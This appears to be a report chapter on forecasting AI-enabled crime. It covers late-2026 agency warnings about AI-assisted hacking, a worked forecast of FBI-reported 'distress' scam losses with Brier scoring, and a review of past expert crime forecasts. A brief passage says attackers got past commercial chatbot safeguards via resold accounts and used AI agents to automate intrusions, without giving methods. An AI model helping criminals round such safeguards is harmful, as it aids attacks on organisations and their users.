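The forum evidence suggested that AI had done little for hackers by July 2026, but within a few months governments were reporting something different. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before,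 but the NCSC did not consider them novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

The FBI issued a new warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that campaigns using AI had been hitting organisations around the world, including government agencies and police forces, since at least October. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. Earlier that week the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American government networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

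The notice never uses the term "artificial intelligence". Following an executive order, the FBI now writes "super intelligence", or SI. This could mislead anyone who tracks AI crime by searching official documents, because the number of notices that mention "AI" could fall while the number about the technology rises. If IC3 also renames its label, the new wording may affect how many victims mention the technology.

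News reports differ over how much the machines did by themselves. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) uses "autonomous" in its headline, but its summary describes hackers using AI agents to automate attacks. A person can choose the target and leave the rest to the program. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks and urged organisations to contain intrusions automatically and have a person approve payments. Automatic containment makes sense if attacks now move faster than staff can react, as the NCSC also described.

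There are few figures so far on criminals' use of AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Such figures can jump for other reasons, since one break-in at a supplier may lead dozens of its customers to file reports. But an eightfold rise is hard to dismiss, and it began at about the time the British and American agencies gave.

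Other events that autumn are poor evidence of a rise in attacks. Skinner notes that widespread technology failures had disrupted Microsoft's services and several federal agencies a few weeks before the FBI's warning. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. Counting every failure as an attack would greatly exaggerate the rise.

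The new reports don't show that the forum studies were wrong, because the Dread data end in January 2026 and the Cambridge data on 10 July. But they show how quickly a finding of "little change" can go out of date. Hughes and colleagues had found that open models were too weak to be much use and that safeguards got in the way on commercial ones. The NCSC's description suggests that attackers had got past both obstacles by using better open models and resold accounts for commercial ones. If so, hacking grew when specific barriers fell, much as robocalls grew when internet telephony made calls cheap.

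One of the two routes was already visible. The Cambridge team had described a lively trade in resold chatbot accounts, which at first served people who had reached their usage limits. Later, many of the sellers were swindlers who took the money and supplied nothing. Dread's members, too, had talked about AI far more in connection with hacking than with anything else. Someone who read the forums for what criminals were buying, as well as what they had achieved, might have been less surprised by what happened in September. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, and the same forums were full of excitement about dark AI, which came to nothing.

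Part of the rise may also be due to investigators learning to recognise the traces of AI agents in attacks they would once have attributed to ordinary software. The NCSC and the FBI have published no count of attacks before and after September, so nobody can say how much of the rise this explains. It can't explain the Japanese figures, which include breaches whether or not AI was involved.

The autumn attacks count as a revived crime, since hacking is much older than language models. The NCSC found that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of them, which implies that the attackers got in by familiar methods. Criminals' gains from the attacks are unknown, and neither agency has given a figure for losses. Stolen data is worth nothing to a criminal until someone buys it or pays to keep it private, so criminals again face the old problem of collecting the money. IC3's report for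 2026, due around April 2027, will probably be the first official American count to include these months.

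## Writing the forecast: a worked example

The FBI put losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, at a little over $5 million for 2025. As an illustration, the forecast below predicts that figure two years later, as cloned voices spread. The published figures it uses are real, but several of the multipliers are judgements that another forecaster could reasonably change.

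### The question and the figure that settles it

A forecast needs a question that two people who disagree about AI would settle in the same way. Here it is:

*How much will victims of all ages report losing in 2027 to callers who pose as a relative or friend in trouble, according to the FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's (IC3's) annual report for that year?*

The report should appear around April 2028. The forecast dates from December 2026, but the latest published figure is for 2025, so it has to cover two years of growth, one of which is almost over. The question includes every distress call, whether or not the voice was cloned, because victims often can't tell.

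Two more rules prevent arguments later. If the FBI publishes no such figure, or gives one only for older victims, the forecast is void. The first published figure counts, because agencies revise their totals. For example, the FTC put all reported fraud losses for 2024 at $12.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $12.8 billion that December.

The starting value is also uncertain, because the FBI wrote only that losses were "over $5 million". In the same chapter it wrote "over $30 million" for $30.3 million and "almost $13 million" for $12.6 million, so the true figure is probably between $5 million and $5.5 million. The example uses $5.2 million.

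The 2025 figure seems to cover victims of all ages, but the earlier figures cover only older victims. The FBI's *2022 Elder Fraud Report* counted almost 400 victims over 60, who lost about $3.8 million. For 2023, The Daily Muck's *Elder Fraud Skyrocketing in Post-Pandemic America* quotes FBI figures of just over 200 complaints and $2.3 million in losses. CyberScoop gives 357 complaints and $2.7 million for 2024.

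People aged 60 and over suffered 63% of the losses in the FBI's wider category of confidence and romance fraud in 2025. If the same share applies to distress scams, older victims lost about $3.3 million, roughly 20% more than in 2024. If they suffered nearly all the distress-scam losses, the rise was about 90%. Part of the apparent near-doubling, from $2.7 million to $5 million, may therefore come from including younger victims' losses in the 2025 figure.

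According to the FTC, victims reported losing $41 million to impostors who posed as family or friends over 12 months in 2018, about eight times the FBI's figure for 2025. The FTC's broader category would be a better measure of the crime, but the agency's annual data book gives only the number of reports in it, not the losses. The forecast is for the FBI's figure, which captures a small part of the crime.

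### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view, which Kahneman had developed with his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky, into a procedure called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new case in that distribution, and move it only for reasons that can be stated.

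Flyvbjerg used it to correct the budgets of roads and railways. Under guidance he helped write for Britain's transport department in 2004, rail planners were to add 40% to their estimate if they could accept an even chance of overspending, and 57% if they could accept only a one-in-five chance. They needed the whole distribution of overruns to choose between those figures, because the average would not have shown how much the extra money reduced the risk.

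Flyvbjerg had dozens of finished railways to work from, but a crime forecaster has a handful of cases and has to argue about whether they are similar, so the procedure gives a much rougher answer. The forecaster still has to look at what happened in the earlier cases before thinking about how frightening a cloned voice is.

### The base rate: growth by contact method

The FTC asks people who report a fraud how the swindler first reached them, so we can see how losses grew as swindlers moved to new channels. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) gives yearly losses for social media from 2020 to 2025, and Fortune (2026) gives the FTC's figure of $134 million for 2019. For other channels, the 2024 losses come from the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) and the 2025 losses from Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion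 in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). The FTC (2025) also reports how losses grew among people aged 60 and over, the usual targets of distress calls.

The periods differ in length, so the last column gives the equivalent growth over two years. For example, losses that grew eightfold in four years are listed as growing 2.8 times, the square root of eight.

| Contact method | Victims | Period | Growth in reported losses | Equivalent over two years |
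|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | All ages | 2019–21 | 5.9 times | 5.9 |
| Social media | All ages | 2021–23 | 1.9 times | 1.9 |
| Social media | All ages | 2023–25 | 1.4 times | 1.4 |
| Social media | 60 and over | 2020–24 | nearly 9 times | 3.0 |
| Text message | 60 and over | 2020–24 | more than 8 times | 2.8 |
| Text message | All ages | 2024–25 | 1.36 times | 1.8 |
| Phone call | All ages | 2024–25 | 1.16 times | 1.3 |
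| Email | All ages | 2024–25 | 1.13 times | 1.3 |
| All methods | 60 and over | 2020–24 | 4 times | 2.0 |

The data miss the early growth of email, which would otherwise be the best case because it is the oldest of the three new channels. The FTC's database deletes reports after about five years, so the email row covers only a period when swindlers had already been using email for a quarter of a century. Only text messages and social media show anything like early growth, and their series also begin years after the channels did.

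Two-year growth therefore ranges from 1.3 to 5.9 times, which is too wide to be useful. Much of the spread comes from growth that had nothing to do with the channel. Losses among people aged 60 and over quadrupled between 2020 and 2024 across all methods, so a channel whose losses grew eightfold grew only twice as much as fraud in general. Dividing by the general growth gives the part that might be due to the channel:

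- **Text messages:** 8 ÷ 4 = 2 over four years, or 1.41 over two.
- **Social media:** 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 over four years, or 1.5 over two.

The middle of these is about 1.45, so losses through a new channel grew about 45% more over two years than fraud losses as a whole. Both channels are part of the total, so this figure slightly understates the difference.

The forecaster now needs a rate for ordinary growth. Losses to phone fraud rose 16% in 2025, and losses to all impostor scams rose about 19%. A rate of 17% a year would multiply losses by 1.17 × 1.17 = 1.37 over two years. That rate could be a little low, because the FTC collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown, and total losses reported to the FBI rose 26% that year. It could also be high, because the FTC's database gained 70 new data sources in 2025, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026).

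Multiplying the two gives 1.37 × 1.45 = 1.99, so the base rate is that reported losses double in two years, from $5.2 million to $10.3 million.

### Adjusting in stated steps

Each adjustment can bring back the bias that the procedure was meant to remove. A forecaster should therefore make few adjustments, and write down the size and reason for each before calculating the result.

**The bottleneck.** A cloned voice mainly makes the people swindlers reach more likely to pay, while a new channel lets them reach more people. In the profit model, the cloned voice raises the share of people who pay but doesn't change the cost of moving the money. According to the FTC, older people who report this scam most often paid with gift cards. In 2018, one in four people aged 70 and over who reported it said they had mailed cash, up from one in fourteen a year earlier. A better voice doesn't make gift cards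 or mailed cash easier to collect.

Someone also has to keep the victim talking. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) found that even when a scam begins online, scammers who pose as officials and companies try to get the victim on the phone, where it is easiest to create fear and urgency. AI can now hold such a conversation, but the evidence so far comes from experiments.

The strongest reason for caution is that the number of people reporting impostors who posed as family or friends fell from 37,340 in 2022 to 33,759 in 2023 and was 34,377 in 2024. Voice-cloning tools became widely available in those years. If cloning worked like a new channel, the number should have risen. The example therefore uses 20% instead of 45% for the channel's extra growth. The figure stays above zero because losses can rise while reports stay level, and because the FBI's 2025 figure may show the beginning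 of a rise.

**Defences.** Regulators have begun to act, though not very directly against this crime. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) reported that state attorneys general had sent warning letters to 37 phone companies over robocall rules. *Generative AI is fueling sophisticated impersonation scams* reported that the FTC had chosen four winners in a competition for tools that detect fake audio.

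Recovering the money is the defence with the best results. In 2024 the FBI and its partner banks froze $469 million, or 72%, of the $651.5 million reported stolen in 2,651 cases. This works for bank transfers but not for cash. Because the remedy for robocalls took at least 12 years, the example assumes that new defences will reduce losses by only 10% by 2027.

**Reporting.** The FBI's new AI label and the publicity about cloned voices may make victims more likely to complain, and staff more likely to sort their complaints under the right heading. Because so few victims report, small changes in reporting have a large effect on reported losses. The FTC cites a study that matched its case records with complaints and found that 6.7% of victims reported in cases where the average loss was over $1,000. If that share rose to 7.7%, reported losses would rise by 15% without any more crime. The example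 uses that 15%, which is plausible because the FTC also cites two economists who found that a redesign of its reporting website substantially increased reports.

| Step | Multiplier | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI figure for 2025 | | $5.2m |
| Ordinary growth in fraud | × 1.37 | $7.1m |
| Extra growth of a new channel | × 1.45 | $10.3m |
| Bottleneck: extra growth cut to 20% | × 1.20/1.45 | $8.5m |
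| Defences | × 0.90 | $7.7m |
| More reporting | × 1.15 | $8.8m |

The central forecast is $8.8 million, a rise of about 70%. It includes the reporting step because the FBI's published figure determines the answer. A police force that wanted to know how much the crime itself would grow should leave that step out and use $7.7 million, a rise of about 48%.

The three adjustments together lower the forecast by only 14%. A different base rate would have changed it far more, so critics should concentrate on the choice of base rate.

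### The range and its probabilities

A single number doesn't show how surprising a result of $6 million or $16 million would be, but past swings in this crime are a rough guide. The FBI's figure for older victims fell by 39% in 2023 and rose by 17% in 2024, and the FTC's figure rose by 58% in 2018, before voice cloning could have affected it.

These changes multiply from year to year, so it makes sense to measure them in logarithms, which treat a halving and a doubling as equally large. The logarithms of 0.61, 1.17 and 1.58 are −0.50, 0.16 and 0.46, and their standard deviation is 0.49. If one year's swing is independent of the next, the standard deviation over two years is 0.49 × √2 = 0.69, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.69 = 2.0.

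On a bell curve of logarithms, there is then about a two-in-three chance that the 2027 figure will be between half and twice the central forecast, or between $4.4 million and $17.6 million. The same curve gives a 79% chance of more than $5 million, 43% of more than $10 million and 12% of more than $20 million. Three yearly changes probably miss the biggest jumps, so the example rounds the chances of large losses up:

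- more than $5 million: **80%**
- more than $10 million: **45%**
- more than $20 million: **15%**

The figure therefore has a 20% chance of being $5 million or less, which would mean no growth. The thresholds are whole millions because the FBI rounds its figures in the text.

### Scoring the forecast

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score weather forecasts in 1950. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the usual modern version is:

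**Brier score = (p − o)²**

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score for several questions is the average of their individual scores. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it gives twice these values.

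Suppose the FBI reports $7 million for 2027. Losses exceeded $5 million but not $10 million or $20 million, so the example scores:

((0.80 − 1)² + (0.45 − 0)² + (0.15 − 0)²) ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.2025 + 0.0225) ÷ 3 = 0.09

The table compares it with three invented rivals at three possible outcomes. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Chance of over $5m / $10m / $20m | Score at $7m | Score at $12m | Score at $25m |
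|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% / 45% / 15% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Expects little growth | 50% / 10% / 2% | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Expects an explosion | 95% / 90% / 70% | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Has no idea | 50% / 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At $7 million the example forecast ties with the forecaster who expected little growth, and at $25 million the alarmist wins easily. Somebody with poor judgement may get lucky on one crime in one year, so finding out who is the better forecaster takes dozens of questions. They should preferably cover different crimes, since all three thresholds here depend on the same figure.

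The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is:

**q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)**

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = q. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that losses will pass $10 million, but says 90% to get people's attention. The expected score rises from 0.24 to 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 expected from a forecast of 50%.

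### What should change the forecast

The FBI's figure for 2026, due around April 2027, should change the forecast most. Growth of 70% over two years is about 30% a year, so the forecast implies roughly $6.8 million for 2026. If the FBI reports $12 million instead, the forecaster should start from there and apply one more year of growth, which gives about $16 million. If it reports $3 million, the new forecast would be about $4 million. The range should also narrow, because only one year of uncertainty would remain.

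The FTC's count of impostors posing as family and friends can help check the reporting step, because the category is older than the FBI's AI label. If the FBI's figure doubles while the FTC's count stays near 34,000, much of the increase probably comes from labelling or publicity. If the FTC's count rises to 50,000, more people are probably getting these calls, though the forecaster should still check whether the FTC has added new sources of reports.

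A change in how victims pay would be a reason to reconsider the bottleneck. Between 2020 and 2024, reported losses by bank transfer among people aged 60 and over grew more than eightfold, and those in cryptocurrency grew more than twentyfold. If distress callers started collecting large sums these ways, the typical loss could far exceed what fits on a few gift cards. The forecaster should then restore some or all of the 45%.

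### Where such forecasts go wrong

The weakest part of the example is the 45%, which is based on only two channels. Both grew over the same four years, which included a pandemic, and the data cover only victims who reported to one agency. Adding a third channel that grew no faster than fraud in general would lower the average multiplier from about 1.45 to 1.28. The FTC lists eight contact methods, including post and online advertisements, and the example uses these two partly because their growth made news. This repeats the selection error and suggests that even the unadjusted 45% is too high.

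Fitting the forecast to the most famous case is worse. Losses to scams on social media grew 5.9 times between 2019 and 2021. Applying that rate to distress scams would give $31 million for 2027, while the same channel's growth between 2023 and 2025 would give $7.3 million. Both rates come from the same agency, and a forecaster could choose the first to alarm people or the second to reassure them.

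A forecaster also has to decide how long growth will last. In early 2022, someone who extended the 2019–21 growth in social media losses for another four years would have forecast about $27 billion for 2025, but victims reported $2.1 billion. Yearly growth had slowed from about 200% in 2021 to about 11% in 2025, though the government shutdown makes the 11% look a little too low. A constant rate is tolerable in the distress example because the forecast covers only two years. A forecast that extended the same 30% a year to 2035 would need to explain what would stop the growth.

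The most common mistake is to leave out the size and date. "Voice cloning will supercharge grandparent scams" can't be given a Brier score, because it includes no probability and no published figure could show whether it came true. To make the warning usable, its author would have to say how likely it is that the FBI's figure for 2027 will pass $10 million. Someone who expects a surge should give a probability well above 45%.

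## How earlier expert forecasts of crime turned out

Several forecasts of computer crime from around 2000 are now old enough to check. Most came from asking experts what new technology would let criminals do. The panels that ranked possible AI crimes in 2018 and 2019 worked in much the same way, so the accuracy of the older forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust their rankings.

### Delphi panels and scenarios

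The usual way to question a panel is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for military use in the early 1950s. Morris (2004), in *The future of netcrime now*, a Home Office study that used a version of it, describes the main features. In outline:

1. The organiser sends every expert the same questions. The experts answer separately and don't know who else is on the panel.
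2. The organiser sorts the answers and sends everyone a summary.
3. The experts answer again after reading the summary, and the organiser can repeat this step.

Anonymity keeps a senior or confident panel member from swaying the rest, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. Experts may also agree only because they follow the same news.

Scenario writers choose a few things that could vary, such as economic growth, and describe what life would be like if they turned out differently. *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention* (Botterman, Cave and colleagues, 2004) used three such futures for a British government project on matters such as identity and surveillance. Department of Justice Canada's *Predicting Crime*, a review of research, points out that scenarios are not really forecasts. At most one of three futures can come true, so the writers know that most of what they describe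 will never happen. Officials can still use the scenarios to check whether a plan would work in all of them.

### The euro, the millennium bug and the aerial

In the winter of 1998/99, Grundy and colleagues named three crime harvests they thought predictable. One would follow the introduction of the euro, "unless very carefully managed". Another would follow the Year 2000 bug. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared they would fail on 1 January 2000. Swindlers were already selling fake repairs, and the group expected sabotage too, because everyone would blame the bug for any breakdown that day. The third would be thefts of digital television equipment, since a distinctive aerial would show thieves which homes had it.

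None of the three developments seems to have produced a notable crime wave. Euro notes and coins arrived in January 2002, and counterfeiters soon copied them, as they had copied francs and marks. The millennium bug caused few serious failures, so it would have given saboteurs little cover. Digital receivers became cheap and common, so an aerial would have been a poor guide for burglars, and burglary kept falling.

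Of the four crimes, counterfeiting, selling sham repairs and burglary were old, and only the sabotage was imagined. So a forecast can start from a well-known crime and still be wrong if the new technology doesn't make that crime much easier or more rewarding. Swindlers were already selling sham repairs, so that item was a report rather than a prediction. Grundy and her colleagues gave no sizes or probabilities, which makes it hard to say how wrong they were.

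### Britain in 2020, as experts saw it in 2000

The British government set up the Foresight Crime Prevention Panel in April 1999 to look as far as 20 years ahead, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). The panel published its first findings in March 2000 and its final report, *Turning the Corner, 2000* (2000), that December. Ken Pease contributed to both the panel's work and the euro forecast, so the two were not independent. *Crime, Technology and the Future* (Davis and Pease, 2000) set out the panel's belief that all crime would continue to be either for gain or an expression of feeling, such as violence and vandalism.

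According to Department of Justice Canada, 80 experts from fields such as policing, insurance, universities and computing completed two questionnaires. One question asked how likely it was that some companies would defraud customers while selling goods over the internet, with answers from "Definitely Not" to "Definitely". Because of the word "some", one fraudulent company would be enough to make "Definitely" correct. Such companies already existed, so the answers could not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

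The panel's work also included two scenarios for 2020, both described in *Re: UK govt 'Foresight' on 2020* (2000), a post to an internet mailing list. In the gloomy one, Meg and Joe work from home on a fenced estate where a siren sounds if outsiders try to cross the barbed wire. In the cheerful one, somebody attempts a robbery and fails.

The table compares the panel's main expectations with what happened.

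| Expectation for 2020 | Old crime or imagined? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves will want people's identities | Old: impersonation | Happened |
| Electronic crime will spread as more data is stored electronically | Mostly old frauds | Happened: about half of property crime was online by 2019 |
| One person will be able to do far more damage | Partly new | Already true in February 2000, when "Mafiaboy" shut down several large websites |
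| Crime will cross borders faster than the police can respond | Old frauds | Happened, as with robocalls and scam compounds |
| Burglars will target homes full of expensive electronics | Old | Theft fell steeply |
| Violence will rise, partly because identity checks cause unrest | Old crime, imagined cause | Violence fell |
| Older people with financial expertise may turn to crime | Old crime, imagined offenders | No sign of a wave |

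The forecasts that came true mostly extended trends that people could already see. LinuxSecurity's *The year is 2020 and its a digicrime nightmare scenario* summed up one of them as a prediction that thieves would want your "whole digital persona" instead of your car stereo. Department of Justice Canada mentions an estimate that American losses linked to stolen identities had nearly doubled in the two years before 1998. By 2013 the Government Office for Science's *Identity Related Crime in the UK* described identity crime as a significant problem for Britain's economy and citizens. The panel deserves credit for predicting that this crime would last and spread, but the crime already existed.

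The prediction about violence depended on three steps. Sellers and landlords would have to check identities much more often, the people they turned away would have to become angry, and that anger would have to turn violent on a large scale. If each step had an even chance, the chance of all three happening was one in eight. The prediction is easy to believe because each step sounds reasonable.

The panel's forecast of elderly criminals came from similar reasoning. Retired people might feel excluded from society, as some young offenders do, and they would have free time and a knowledge of banks. Department of Justice Canada noted that there was little evidence of this yet. The panel was right that age would matter to fraud, but it has mattered mainly among victims, with older people losing more per complaint than others.

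The burglary prediction assumed, more plausibly, that people who own more expensive things will have more stolen. The Association of British Insurers made the same mistake that year. E-Commerce Times' *UK Set for Cybercrime Surge* reports that the association expected online crime to grow over the next 20 years without any fall in traditional crime. The association was right about online fraud, bogus internet shops and hackers for hire, but theft continued to fall.

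The insurers also thought counterfeiters would copy valuable items such as phone cards, which hardly anyone now uses. Lists of likely targets go out of date quickly. Department of Justice Canada used the Home Office's list of qualities that attract thieves to suggest that portable DVD players and wearable computers would be among the next things stolen. Thieves did want small, valuable electronic goods that were easy to sell, but they wanted phones most, so the qualities were a better guide than the named products.

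### A list of 101 threats

Between October 2002 and February 2003, Morris asked a panel of 48 people what computer criminals would be doing in two to five years. About a third worked in information security, and others came from the police, universities and fraud prevention. The team considered inviting hackers but dropped the idea, partly because it could not check their competence.

The panel sent in about 2,500 comments, which the team condensed into 101 criminal threats, along with lists of risky technologies and possible responses. In the second round, 38 experts commented on the threats and rated them. This was a loose use of the Delphi method, because each expert rated a threat only once and could not revise the rating after seeing everyone else's.

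By the study's categories, 67 of the 101 threats extended crimes that existed before computers, such as fraud, extortion, espionage, piracy and the sexual abuse of children. Another 22 were attacks on computers and networks, and 12 had no category. Few of the 22 were new either, since people had been writing viruses for years. Morris concluded that much of the list was old crime committed in new ways. Some threats that looked original in the first round had reached the courts before the survey ended, so the panel was often describing crimes that were already being committed.

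The experts rated how each threat would compare with its current level in three to five years. A rating of 1 meant a highly significant threat, 2 a significant one and 3 no change. Averaging the ratings within some of the categories gives:

| Category | Threats | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Online sexual abuse of children | 12 | 2.07 |
| Malicious software | 8 | 2.19 |
| Fraud | 20 | 2.43 |
| Extortion | 8 | 2.56 |
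| All threats | 101 | 2.34 |

The experts therefore expected malicious software to grow and extortion to change much less. Ransomware later combined the two. The panel gave two of its lowest ratings to threats to corrupt a victim's data (2.69) and threats to steal it (2.81), and such threats became the main business of ransomware gangs. But ransomware became a large industry only in the 2010s, so the low ratings may have been right for the period the panel was forecasting, which ended by 2008.

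Advance-fee fraud by email scored 2.70, and only six threats ranked below it. There is no good count of it for those years, so nobody can say whether the experts were right to expect little change. Fake investments and similar services scored 2.30, close to the average for all threats. But by the FBI's figures, investment fraud now costs Americans far more than any of the technical attacks the panel ranked above it.

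The list is missing two other expensive frauds, business email compromise and romance fraud. Losses reported to the FBI for 2025 were about $3 billion for the first and nearly $1 billion for the second. Both extend old swindles and need very little technical skill, which may be why a panel with so many security specialists overlooked them. It is also possible that someone mentioned them in an answer that the team merged into a broader item.

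Some of the more imaginative items came true, but late. The panel feared that viruses would damage or expose data on home devices such as television boxes. In 2016 criminals took over large numbers of home cameras and routers, but mainly to flood websites with traffic. The use of photo-editing software to fake sexual images of children got a rating of 2.50, the second-lowest in its category. Two decades later, AI image generators made such pictures much easier to produce.

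Small differences between ratings mean little, because all the ratings were between 1.88 and 3.06 and only 15 to 35 people rated each threat. Morris also wondered whether heavy press coverage of online child abuse had influenced the panel, since that subject took seven of the top ten places. It may have, but the very large number of reports the American clearing house now receives suggests the rating was sound.

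It would be unfair to count every item that didn't happen as a false alarm. Morris presented the ratings only as a rough guide to priorities, and a list of threats is more like a safety checklist than a prediction. Including an unlikely danger does little harm, and the worst failure is to leave out a likely one. By that standard the panel did well, because it missed only a few of the big computer crimes of the next 20 years. But a police force that can prepare for only ten threats needs to know which ones matter most, and the ranking put the swindles that would take the most money in the middle or near the bottom.

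### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

A panel could use Grundy and colleagues' point about heeded warnings to excuse every failed forecast. A forecaster should therefore check whether anybody took precautions, whether the crime grew where nobody did, and whether it was already falling before the warning.

Repairs to the Year 2000 bug could have prevented sabotage, since governments and companies spent huge sums on them and saboteurs could not hide behind computer failures when the computers kept working. But Italy and other countries that had reportedly spent much less also had few failures, which suggests that the danger was smaller than people feared, with or without the repairs. The repairs were meant to prevent breakdowns, and any effect on sabotage was a by-product.

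The government acted on the Foresight panel's warnings. The minister's answer in Hansard lists a framework for a national strategy on electronic crime, research into a code that would get manufacturers to make products harder to exploit, and a review of gaps in the science of crime prevention. The trade magazine Building reported that the Home Office minister Charles Clarke also pointed to a National High-Tech Crime Unit with £25 million and 80 "cybercops". But the government had already created the unit by then, so the panel can't take credit for it.

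Electronic crime grew despite the warning, though the warning may have reduced the growth. Theft fell, but it had already been falling for five years when the panel reported. Few of these forecasts seem to have missed because people heeded them. The forecasts about the aerial, violent unrest and elderly criminals were wrong even though nobody seems to have done much to prevent what they predicted.

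### Forecasts built from crime figures

Statisticians who worked from decades of data did no better. Department of Justice Canada reviewed several of their forecasts. In 1978 James Fox expected American crime to level out in the 1980s and rise in the 1990s. He was right about the 1980s, but crime fell in the 1990s. Simon Field, using British data for the Home Office, linked property crime to consumer spending and expected a rise from 1999 to 2003. Crime kept falling in 1999 and 2000 while the economy grew.

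Using the same British data and similar models, Dhiri and colleagues predicted in a 1999 Home Office study that property crime would rise, while Derek Deadman predicted a slight fall in burglary. The forecasts by Dhiri and colleagues ranged from burglaries and thefts about 40% above their 1997 level by 2000 to burglary below its 1997 level, a range too wide to help a police force much with planning.

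A range of forecasts can also be too narrow. In 1996 Allan Abrahamse projected California's homicide arrest rate up to 2021. Compared with 1994, he projected that the rate would nearly double under pessimistic assumptions, rise by 28% under middle ones, and fall by 14% under optimistic ones. California's homicide rate in 2021 was about half that of 1994. If arrests fell roughly in proportion to homicides, even the optimistic forecast was much too high.

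In *Assessing the Predictability of Social and Economic Time-Series Data*, Ormerod and Smith tested the Home Office models more directly. They fitted each model to the figures from 1952 up to a certain year, used it to predict the next year, and compared the prediction with the recorded change.

| Crime and year | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary, 1997 | −4.3% | −13.6% |
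| Burglary, 1998 | −1.1% | −5.0% |
| Theft, 1997 | +2.7% | −9.5% |
| Theft, 1998 | +3.5% | −1.4% |

The predictions missed by an average of 7.6 percentage points, while predicting no change every time would have missed by 7.4. Ormerod and Smith also gave the models the true economic and population figures for the year they were predicting, which no real forecaster would have.

Ormerod and Smith blamed poor crime forecasts on the data. They tested whether past changes in crime contained any information about later ones by measuring how strongly each year's change moved together with changes in earlier years. They ran the same test on 5,000 series of random numbers for comparison. Burglary and violent crime showed only slightly more pattern than 95% of the random series. Even this small difference may be overstated, because the researchers tried gaps of 4 to 12 years and reported the ones with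 the most pattern. They concluded that yearly forecasts would be poor regardless of theory or technique.

Past crime figures can contain little information about future crime even when something else, such as the spread of better locks, contains a lot. The Home Office burglary model used the stock of consumer goods and the number of young men, but their relationship to burglary kept changing. With data up to 1989, a 1% increase in young men went with a 1.9% increase in burglary. With data up to 1995, the figure was 1.0%. The model had found a connection that held for part of the post-war period, and nobody could tell from the equation when it would stop.

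The model also assumed, like the Foresight panel and the insurers, that more goods would mean more theft. It most likely failed because security improved, which Farrell and Birks thought was the explanation that best fitted the crime drop. Department of Justice Canada observed that such models left out technology, policing and private security because those are hard to measure over time. The model therefore used decades of crime data but did not include security, which was most likely the main reason crime stopped growing.

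A history-based forecast could repeat the Home Office's mistake, with fewer numbers, if it recorded only how fast fraud grew after the telephone or email. The remedy field therefore matters as much as the growth field, and the forecaster has to ask which remedies could work against AI. It is also worth testing the forecast against an assumption of no change. For the distress scams in the worked example, that assumption puts 2027 losses at the 2025 level, and the forecast is useful only if it comes closer to the actual losses.

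## Scoring both kinds of forecast on AI crime

Two groups of experts listed the crimes they expected from AI before most of those crimes existed. One met in Oxford in 2017 and the other at University College London (UCL) in 2019. Both lists are now old enough to check against what criminals had done by late 2026. We can also use them to test the history-based method, by checking whether a forecaster who ignored the experts' rankings and picked only the items that extended a known crime would have done better.

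### What the two groups forecast

Thirty-one people attended the two-day UCL workshop in February 2019. Fourteen were academics, ten came from the police, defence and government, and seven worked for companies. The organisers had collected possible crimes from research, news and fiction, and the delegates could add their own. The delegates mostly looked up to 15 years ahead.

Working in small mixed groups, the delegates rated each crime in four ways:

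- **Harm** to the victim or to society.
- **Criminal profit**, meaning how far the crime would achieve its aim, so terror counted as well as money.
- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime would be.
- **Defeatability**, for which a high score confusingly meant that the crime would be hard to stop.

For each rating, a group arranged sticky notes on a grid of seven columns, which had room for one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes. The columns counted from −3 to +3. The shape of the grid forced most crimes into the middle, so no group could call everything severe. The organisers averaged the groups' scores, put the four ratings on a common scale and combined them:

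**severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]**

The first sum stands for the chance that the crime would succeed, and the second for the damage it would do. Severity is the smaller of the two, so a crime ranks high only if both are high. For example, using invented scores, a fraud that gets 1 for achievability and 0.5 for everything else has a severity of 1, the smaller of 1.5 and 1. A catastrophe that gets 2 for both harm and profit, 0.5 for defeatability and −1.5 for achievability has a severity of −1, the smaller of −1 and 4, so it ranks well below the fraud.

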